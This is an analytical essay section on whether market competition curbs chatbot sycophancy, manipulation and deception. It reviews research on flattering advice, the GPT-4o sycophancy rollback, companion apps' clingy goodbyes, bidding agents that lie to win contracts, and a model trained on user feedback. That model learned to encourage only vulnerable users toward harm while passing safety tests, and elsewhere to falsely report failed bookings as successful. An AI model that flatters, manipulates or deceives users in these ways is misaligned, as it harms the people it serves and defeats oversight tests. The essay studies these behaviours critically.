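Metz reports that by April 2018 the change was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. Facebook responded by giving more weight to recommended videos, and by September it was using a similar mix in 11 countries. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that the 2018 approach no longer increased the number of visits. Losing users made Facebook change course much faster than the complaints about anger had. But Facebook was correcting the loss of users, and showing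 more video does not necessarily reduce outrage.

Like the Twitter audit, the Facebook case is evidence about engagement. Facebook kept a feature that its own staff thought harmful because the feature improved the metrics the company watched. Fear of losing users was one motive, so competition may have contributed, but the documents don't show what Facebook would have done with more or fewer rivals.

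### What apps do when they lose rivals

Two studies of app markets measure competition more directly, and both suggest that it restrains intrusive data collection. Collecting data about users is different from flattering them or holding their attention, though companies can use the data to do either.

Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2019), in *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, studied more than 1.5 million apps on Google's store over two years and found that apps collected more data in concentrated markets. Apps with larger market shares also collected more than their smaller rivals. The researchers identified competing apps from the similar apps Google suggests on each app's page, and estimated market shares from installations and ratings. To measure data collection, they identified 25 privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts (ZEW, *Apps in Less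 Competitive Markets Collect More User Data*).

This pattern has two opposite explanations. Apps without strong rivals may collect more data because their users have few alternatives. Or apps that collect more data may win, perhaps because the data helps them hold attention and sell ads, in which case competition would favor intrusive apps. Kesler and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect by using outside changes in competition, and they still found the pattern.

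In *Competition and Privacy*, Wang (2026) used a cleaner test from China. The government blocks many foreign apps, but people used to reach them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is connecting from. The government restricted VPNs in January 2017, and by March 2018 all 49 leading VPN apps were gone from Apple's Chinese store. Chinese news, chat and video apps then had fewer rivals, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Banking and weather apps, which had no important blocked rivals, were largely unaffected.

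Wang extracted the permissions that apps requested from more than 300,000 old installation files. He compared the apps that lost rivals with a weighted mix of unaffected apps that had followed the same trend before 2017. After the loss, the affected apps requested about 3% more permissions, or roughly one extra permission each. The increase was 5.4% in markets where the blocked foreign apps had been most popular, and small enough to be chance in markets where none had been popular.

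The government was also tightening its control of the internet, which might have led apps to collect more data. To check this, Wang compared two kinds of news app that faced the same rules. Apps covering national and world news, which had competed with blocked foreign newspapers, increased their requests for sensitive permissions by 7.6%. Regional news apps, which had not competed with those newspapers, showed no clear increase. The affected apps did not add many new functions, and Wang attributes the extra permissions to efforts to hold users' attention and make money from it.

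The effect is modest, and it may not apply as well to other cases because the foreign apps that disappeared had generally requested fewer permissions than the Chinese ones. Losing intrusive rivals might have had a different effect. Dewatripont and Tirole's model also suggests that the conduct of a company's rivals can matter more than their number. Wang cites earlier research that found larger firms collecting less sensitive data than smaller ones. This seems to contradict both studies, but a large firm can still face strong competitors, so firm size need not have the same effect as a lack of competition.

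Apps became more intrusive mainly where users were less likely to notice or leave. Android grants most permissions without asking the user, and requests for the less noticeable ones rose by about 3% whether or not the remaining Chinese apps differed much in how they treated privacy. Android asks the user to approve or refuse the most sensitive permissions. Requests for these rose by about 2% in markets where the remaining apps treated privacy similarly, but did not clearly increase where users could still switch to a more private app.

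## Whether users choose chatbots that flatter and hold on to them

In China, users' ability to switch to a more private app seems to have limited data collection, but switching restrains a company only if users dislike what it is doing. If users enjoy flattery, they may switch to the chatbot that flatters them most.

People may enjoy a chatbot's answers without continuing to use it or approving of it on reflection. Someone who has quarreled with their sister may enjoy hearing that they were right, but may not still be using that chatbot in six months. If they learned that it sides with almost every user, they might also wish they had asked somebody else. Companies earn money from what people use and pay for, so users' judgments on reflection affect a company only if they change what users do. Most of the evidence concerns what people like in the moment.

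### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from people with advice from 11 language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The researchers gave the models 11,587 prompts. About 3,000 asked for everyday advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly. In all of these, readers had voted against the writer. The rest described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

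A language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the tested models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the writer's side in 51% of the Reddit conflicts.

Some of these figures are easy to misread. Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the everyday cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because the paper's charts show the gap as a difference from 39%, so the models' rate would be about 87%. The rates for everyday advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts. The average endorsement rate among replies that took a side was 47%, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one harmful act in ten. In the Reddit comparison, the human rate is zero because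 the researchers chose only posts that readers had condemned, though they report that the result holds with other baselines, such as the judgments of online workers.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half the chatbots endorsed the person's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half did not.

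After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the other one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects. Participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of the messages from people who had received critical advice contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% from people who had received sycophantic advice.

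People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some people that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but the flattery influenced them just as much, so labeling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to protect them.

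The experiments measured what people liked in the moment and what they expected to do later. Each person dealt with one chatbot on one occasion, so nobody chose between two products or had the chance to return. The critical chatbot was also a weak competitor, because it disapproved of what people had done. A rival company could offer a chatbot that disagrees tactfully or helps the user see the other person's side without giving a verdict. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because readers often took neutral replies as agreement.

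Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. This is plausible if people keep the chatbot that makes the best first impression. A user whose sister stops speaking to them could turn against a chatbot that encouraged the quarrel, but only if they realize that different advice might have ended it.

### How users' ratings shape the next model

Users' momentary preferences can change a chatbot even if nobody switches to a rival, because companies use user ratings to train models and to decide which ones to release. Which replies become more common in training depends on the balance between reward signals.

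Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business idea. A frank reply scores 8 out of 10 on accuracy and safety but only 4 on how much users like it. A flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6. Training will then make flattery more common, though nobody at the company has asked for it. Researchers can create a similar pressure by training models on simulated audiences.

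OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented real case. It combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

Before release, automatic tests of the new model's abilities and personality generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The A/B test favored the new model, and the only contrary evidence OpenAI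 had was these testers' vague unease.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because, like the training, it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people was therefore likely to do well on it. The test also tracked side-by-side preferences and usage, but OpenAI later said it lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

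Users' feedback therefore favored the update in the small test but opposed it within days of the full release. One possible reason is that a person in a test sees only their own conversations, in which praise may seem deserved. Once everyone has the same model, people can compare answers and notice that it praises everybody. If so, some users liked the flattery at first but rejected it after learning that others received it too. But OpenAI did not report how many people complained or whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT, so the case does not show that the company would have lost users by keeping the update.

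OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and give feedback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised changes to training and system prompts, and said that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Offering more personalities could help people who want blunt answers, but it could also let others choose constant agreement.

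### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model options. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a creative partner. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since users on the free plan could not. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Nearly all of those with access still used something else on a given day. Some may simply have kept the default model, so this does not show that they disliked GPT-4o.

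The protests are better evidence of a lasting preference than ratings after a single conversation, because many protesters had used GPT-4o for months and missed it when it was gone. Many also defended their choice publicly, which is closer to endorsing it on reflection. However, they were not a representative sample of users, and they were not asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Many said they valued the model's warmth or its help with creative writing. Liking warmth is not the same as liking sycophancy, because a warm chatbot can still tell users they are wrong.

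The case also shows that what happens to a product depends on more than how many people want it. A small group of subscribers was enough to make OpenAI restore GPT-4o, but OpenAI could later disappoint them because it had hundreds of millions of other users. A companion app that depended on the same people for most of its revenue would find this much harder.

### Which goodbyes make people want to quit

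Companion apps can hold on to users more directly by making it awkward to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested five commercial apps and found that 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative. They sorted these replies by tactic and tested five tactics in the farewell experiment described earlier.

They then ran a separate experiment on what the tactics might cost a company. In it, 1,137 American adults imagined using a companion app, read a short exchange in which the user said goodbye and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table puts the three sets of results together:

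| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | n/a | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| "I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |

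The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. In another 3%, the chatbot carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

The last three tactics in the table clearly made people more inclined to quit, and also more inclined to criticize the app to others. This is evidence against the idea that competition always favors whatever holds people's attention. If a plain app loses 10% of its users each month and an equally popular clingy one loses 11%, with no new users for either, then however many extra messages the clingy app's users send, its share falls from half to 40% of their combined users after three years.

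But the tactic that held people longest, the "one more thing" reply, left them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. It drew more than twice as many messages as any other tactic. A company that tested all five tactics and dropped those that drove users away would keep this one. Customers' displeasure could therefore rid the market of the crudest manipulation but not the most effective kind.

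De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people don't punish this tactic because they don't recognize it as manipulative. Their data only partly support this, because people rated all five tactics, including "one more thing", as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. Some people evidently notice a mild manipulation and don't mind it enough to leave.

Participants in this experiment read a single exchange with an imaginary product and did not quit a real app. The neutral reply was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the manipulative replies look better. Participants also saw the "one more thing" line only once. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, but someone who sees it every night may find it tiresome, especially if the chatbot has nothing interesting to add.

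The number of extra messages also overstates how much people wanted to stay. If a chatbot tells a departing user that there is one more thing, even asking what it is counts as an extra message. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 43% answered politely, often softening their goodbye as they would with a person. One person kept reassuring a chatbot that said it was afraid of being alone.

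The total gain in use may also be small. In three sets of chatbot conversations the researchers examined, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye. If 12% of an app's conversations end with one, using the "one more thing" reply every time would add about 0.4 messages to the average conversation. The effect would fall mostly on the heaviest users, because people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations.

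The apps' mix of tactics does not look like the product of strong competition. Only about a sixth of the manipulative replies used the most effective tactic, while about half used one of the three that made people want to quit. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or some unplanned side effect. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters that the app displayed, so a line such as "No, you're not going" may be part of a dramatic role that users enjoy. If companies begin to test systematically how their chatbots respond to goodbyes, the clumsy tactics could become rarer and the subtle ones more common.

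### The people who come for company

People who want a chatbot's company may respond differently from people who want help with a task. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, reports that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that the research found 81% of people aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and more than half used them for homework or hobbies. About 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to.

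These figures cover all chatbots, so they do not show how many children use companion apps. They suggest that companionship is a minority use among children, though 9% of such a large group is still a lot of children. The figures also do not show whether people chose a chatbot because it flatters them. Among adults, Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that users increasingly turn to AI tools for personal support and emotional advice, so demand for this kind of support appears to be growing.

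A companion app that depends on subscriptions has a reason to please the few users who pay, even if it annoys many who don't, so a minority can have a large influence on the app. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, reports that fewer than 5% of companion app users pay for a subscription. Character.ai, which has more than 20 million monthly users, offers a free version and a subscription at $9.99 a month.

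A hypothetical app has 1,000 users, 40 of whom pay $10 a month, so it brings in $400 a month. The company then makes its characters clingier, which drives away 200 of the free users but persuades ten others to subscribe. The app now has 800 users and brings in $500 a month. Investors who judge it by revenue will see 25% growth, even though far more users left because of the change than subscribed because of it.

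Advertising would change the result. If each free user brought in 50 cents a month from ads, revenue would be $880 before the change and $875 after it, so the company would gain nothing from the clingier characters. Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations, but it can also make it more careful not to lose free users.

Most companion apps are too new to show which approach lasts. Rijo reports that the analytics company Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of them launched that year. The top 10% of apps took 89% of the category's revenue. De Freitas and colleagues write that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose many of their users in the long run.

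### Confiding in a chatbot and feeling worse

Users who do stay for months may benefit from a companion or depend on it in a harmful way. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), by Stanford researchers in *Nature Human Behaviour*, examined how people's use of companions relates to how they feel. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 Character.ai users. The researchers also analyzed 4,363 chat sessions donated by 244 participants, averaging about 95 messages each. They looked at what people used the chatbot for, how intensively they used it and how much they revealed about themselves.

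Stanford University (2026) reports that people who were more willing to share sensitive personal information with their AI companions tended to have lower well-being. Confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) adds that well-being was lower among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions.

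Two of the researchers, Zhang and Zhao, suspect that confiding in a chatbot helps less because it cannot share personal experiences in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations. They also point out that companies design companions to keep people engaged. Zhang compares the result to a "social snack", which satisfies people briefly without giving them what they need.

The correlation does not establish that confiding makes people unhappy, because unhappy people may confide more. Suppose 100 lonely people each have a well-being score of 40 out of 100, and confiding in a chatbot raises it to 45. Another 100 people each have a score of 70 and feel no need to confide. In a survey, those who confide would score 25 points lower, even though confiding helped all of them. An event such as a divorce could also both lower a person's well-being and give them more to confide about.

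A survey of current users also misses everyone who has left. Some people may have stopped using a companion because they felt better, and leaving them out would make companions look more harmful than they are. Others may have felt worse and deleted the app, and leaving them out would make companions look safer. The donated chats record what people said, so they do not depend on memory, but people willing to share private conversations may differ from people who are not.

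Other research suggests that the effects may change over time. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work as evidence that companions can relieve loneliness, including a study in which people talked to one for 15 minutes a day for a week. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study, led by Aalto University in Finland, of users' mental health and social lives over two years. The study found that companions can comfort people at first, but that relying on them for emotional support can draw people away from important relationships. If both findings are right, a person could have good reason to use a companion on any given evening and still regret having relied on it for two years.

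To learn whether users would, on reflection, endorse choosing chatbots that flatter and hold on to them, researchers would have to ask them directly. They could tell people how often their chatbot agrees with users in general, then offer them a franker version. They could also measure what people would pay for a companion that doesn't protest when they leave, as Allcott and colleagues did for limits on social media use. Some users might refuse both offers, which would make it harder to say that the chatbot had manipulated them. Others might resemble the students who used TikTok but would have paid to live in a world without it, although use of a private companion puts less pressure on other people to join.

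Whether confiding in a chatbot makes people lonelier affects how investors should interpret a companion app's user figures. If loneliness leads people to confide in a chatbot, and doing so makes them lonelier, an app could keep its users for years because it was making their lives worse. Its user figures would look the same as those of an app that was helping them.

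## Experiments in which language models adapt to a market

User numbers for a real app rarely show why its chatbot came to behave as it does. In a simulated market, researchers can choose the rule that decides which language models survive, run the market several times, and then change the rule to see what difference it makes. They also know which statements are true, so they can count how often a model gets something wrong or lies.

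### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market of this kind to meet the three conditions for selection: variation, inheritance and unequal growth. Each run began with 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts. The same model had written these prompts by varying a short original. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

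Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. Agents in the accuracy market paid only for wrong answers, at 500 units each, while agents in the length market paid only for the tokens (words or parts of words) they wrote, at one unit each. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The agents and the model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the prices or the bankruptcies, so they could not plan around them.

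At the start, the agents answered 37% of problems correctly and used about 310 tokens on each. An average agent therefore lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market and about 210 in the length market, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round of either. To break even, it had to answer 80% of problems correctly in the accuracy market or cut its answers to 100 tokens in the length market.

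Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral version with no payments or bankruptcies ten times, replacing two random agents each round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Length market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
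| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Both markets started with the same kind of agent, but the agents changed in opposite directions. By the end, prompts in the accuracy market included lines such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the length market included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten length-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. The length market had not finished changing. Its average agent was still losing 60 units a round, while the average agent in the accuracy market made a profit of 70.

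### Selection or copying bias

In the neutral version, no prompt had any advantage, but accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The model may tend to write longer and more careful prompts when asked to vary one, in which case repeated copying would make agents more accurate without any selection. The rise could also be chance, since there were only ten runs. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039) but not after Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.117).

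The fair comparison for both markets is therefore the neutral version's 67% accuracy, not the initial 37%. Against that baseline, selection raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in the accuracy market and lowered it by 57 in the length market. The fall is the more convincing result, because selection had to overcome whatever bias the copying introduced. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute all four changes in the two markets to selection except the longer answers in the accuracy market, since answers also got longer in the neutral version.

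The 27-point figure may be an underestimate. The neutral version replaced two agents a round, while the accuracy market replaced fewer than one on average, so copying bias had fewer chances to raise accuracy in the accuracy market.

### Why accuracy collapsed when only length cost money

Accuracy fell in the length market even though no agent earned anything extra by being wrong. It was a correlated trait, meaning that it changed because it was linked to a trait under selection, in this case length. The researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode, so agents had to do their reasoning in the text they wrote. Agents that wrote less reasoned less and made more mistakes.

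Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average answer length and average accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral version alone, so the link comes from the model, not the markets. A correlation of 0.82 means that if the surviving agents write answers one standard deviation shorter than the average agent's, they will also tend to be about 0.82 standard deviations less accurate.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which the market charges for both errors and length. By their figures, a careful agent writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time, while a terse one writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time. If the market charged one unit per token, the careful agent would pay 283 units more for length each round but make 0.84 fewer errors on average. It would do better only if the fine for an error were more than 283 ÷ 0.84, or about 337 units. With a smaller fine,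 such as 300 units, the market would still favor the terse agent.

Flattery could spread through a chatbot market in the same way if it accompanies a trait that earns money. A company that keeps whichever version brings users back most often may end up with a more flattering chatbot, even if users came back for its warmth or speed. Good traits could also spread this way. If accurate models also tended to admit uncertainty, a market that paid for accuracy would get more honest models too.

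The length market depends on customers who pay the full price without checking the answer. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor agents are less likely to succeed where buyers verify the work. A business that buys arithmetic would soon notice wrong sums, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive their sister has no correct answer to check the advice against.

### Training models to please an audience

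El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to beat a competitor, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues changed only the instructions a model received. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

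For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the two messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience picked. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

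Each trained model then competed with its original version on new material. After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of the choices, while Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% and its sales pitches 55.9%. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, winning 50.5%.

GPT-4o checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after text feedback:

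| Harm | Qwen | Relative change | Llama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | +12% | 23.02% → 24.97% | +8% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | +16% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +40% |
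| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Several of the relative increases start from very low rates. With 1,024 products in the test, Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation amounts to three or four more pitches. Qwen's disinformation rose more, from about 17 posts to about 49. The disinformation test was strict, since it counted a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78.

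Llama is the exception, because its posts were chosen over the untrained model's 52.4% of the time while containing less disinformation. A model can therefore become more popular and more truthful at once. The two models' disinformation rates started far apart, but both ended near 5%.

### The headline figures

El and Zou's abstract, which they kept for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 percentage points and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The election figures come from different models as well as different methods. The 4.9% gain in votes is from Llama after text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5%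 rise in populism are from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from one model trained with one method.

The 14.0% rise is also fragile. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the other check, in which the rate rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. Qwen's increase in disinformation was much more consistent across checks.

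El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, but had no biography. Training again made the models more successful. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, similar to the increases with the first audience. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, disinformation in posts rose by only 9%, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The behavior a model learns therefore depends on its audience, and neither audience consisted of real customers.

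In one test with real people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share predicted using simulated buyers. Simulated buyers can therefore be a good guide to first impressions, at least for sales pitches. But the participants never received a product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product listing did not mention silicone. A real buyer might return the case or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalize invented details in ways that simulated users did not.

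### How much of the success came from the harm

GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches for misrepresentation. If those pitches had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to Llama's success rate. The rate rose by 5.9 points, so most of the gain came from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag. At most 6.7% of Qwen's posts failed either of the two tests for posts, which could explain no more than 3.3 points of its 7.5-point gain. The same calculation cannot show whether populism explains the election results, because GPT-4o found it in at least a quarter of the campaign statements.

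For sales and social media, a company could probably discard the flagged messages and keep most of its advantage. Misrepresentation also rose in Qwen's sales pitches, which barely sold better. In these cases, the harm seems more likely to have accompanied the models' success than to have caused it. However, the tests may have missed milder exaggeration. For instance, after rejection fine-tuning, Llama or Qwen could praise a product's "high-quality materials" without stating anything plainly false.

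Training itself may also have increased the harm, whatever the audience preferred, just as copying may have raised accuracy in the arithmetic experiment. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of training. They could separate the two by training another copy on messages picked at random, a control like Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral version.

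A company has to look for harm before it can remove it, but El and Zou point out that companies often have little reason to look, because most of the harm falls on the public. They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the election material, but they found no comparable barrier to training a model for sales or social media engagement.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

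*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a chance to change their sales pitch after losing a customer. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a client's contract. Each agent knew its own costs, abilities and delivery times, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents said. In one scenario, a junior web developer fits the client's budget but will miss the deadline, while a senior one can meet the deadline but costs too much, so neither can truthfully promise everything the client wants.

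After a session, one of the agents learned whether it had won, considered why, and rewrote its own instructions once. Ying and colleagues tested six models that ranked near the top in October 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The results below are for agents whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, and give the range across the six models:

| Measure | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
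|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents were already lying in most sessions before they had any experience of winning or losing, so the rewrite strengthened an existing tendency. Ying and colleagues instead describe the result as the spontaneous emergence of deception. The increase in contracts won is also hard to interpret, because before the rewrite the success rates of the first and second bidder add up to no more than 12% for any model, even though the client was instructed to choose one of the two every time.

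In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues encouraged some agents to be honest and others to deceive when rewriting their own instructions. The agents encouraged to be honest still said something false in about 40% of their turns, and with two of the three models they made more false claims per session than agents given no encouragement either way. Gemini won every contract after encouragement to be honest, but because both groups made false claims, this doesn't show that honest agents can compete. The deceptive instructions transferred better to new contracts. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with those instructions, while Qwen won 67% with the instructions written after encouragement to be honest.

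The advice to be honest included a warning that getting caught would ruin the agent's reputation, but no agent could get caught. Another model checked each statement against the facts and recorded the lies, without telling the client. The client never waited for a late website or had to decide whether to hire the same developer again, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out long-term reputation. Two human experts who read 50 of the sessions agreed with 96% of the client's choices, so GPT-4o was probably a reasonable stand-in for someone who knows only what the bidders say.

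Ying and colleagues also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a biologist's term for behavior that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. One rewrite by one agent cannot establish this. Researchers would need to fill a market with deceivers, add a few honest bidders and see whether the honest ones spread, preferably with clients who remember how their last contract turned out. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the study examined agents that revise themselves rather than selection within a population.

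### Manipulating only the users who reward it

An older experiment suggests that the average user's preferences may not protect a vulnerable minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice. A minority, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to do the harmful thing.

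Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This approach earns the most good ratings. Among 1,000 users, encouraging those 20 and giving the rest sound advice pleases everyone, whereas giving all of them sound advice pleases 980 and encouraging all of them pleases 20.

A model that targets only the 2% of users who are susceptible is hard to detect. A tester who imitates 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never imitating a susceptible one. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted this 2% scored about the same as the original model.

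Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behavior did little to stop the manipulation, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings and backfired in another, where the chatbot's booking tool always failed. The model there had learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and began to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

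The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful advice, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small number is enough for a model to learn to give such advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that real users' ratings can affect a commercial product, although the updated model's flattery was not limited to a few vulnerable users.

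The models trained by El and Zou and by Williams and colleagues were also far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Williams and colleagues got similar results with a model more than three times as large, which makes it less likely that the problem is limited to very small models. A leading model might recognize vulnerable users from subtler clues, or its safety training might withstand the pressure better, but neither experiment can show which.

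### Whether AI evolves by natural selection

Pilgrim and colleagues intended their market experiment partly as evidence in a dispute that had been mostly theoretical. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among AI developers already amounts to natural selection and will favor selfish AIs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the AI intends this. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish, because people lose some control over how AIs work.

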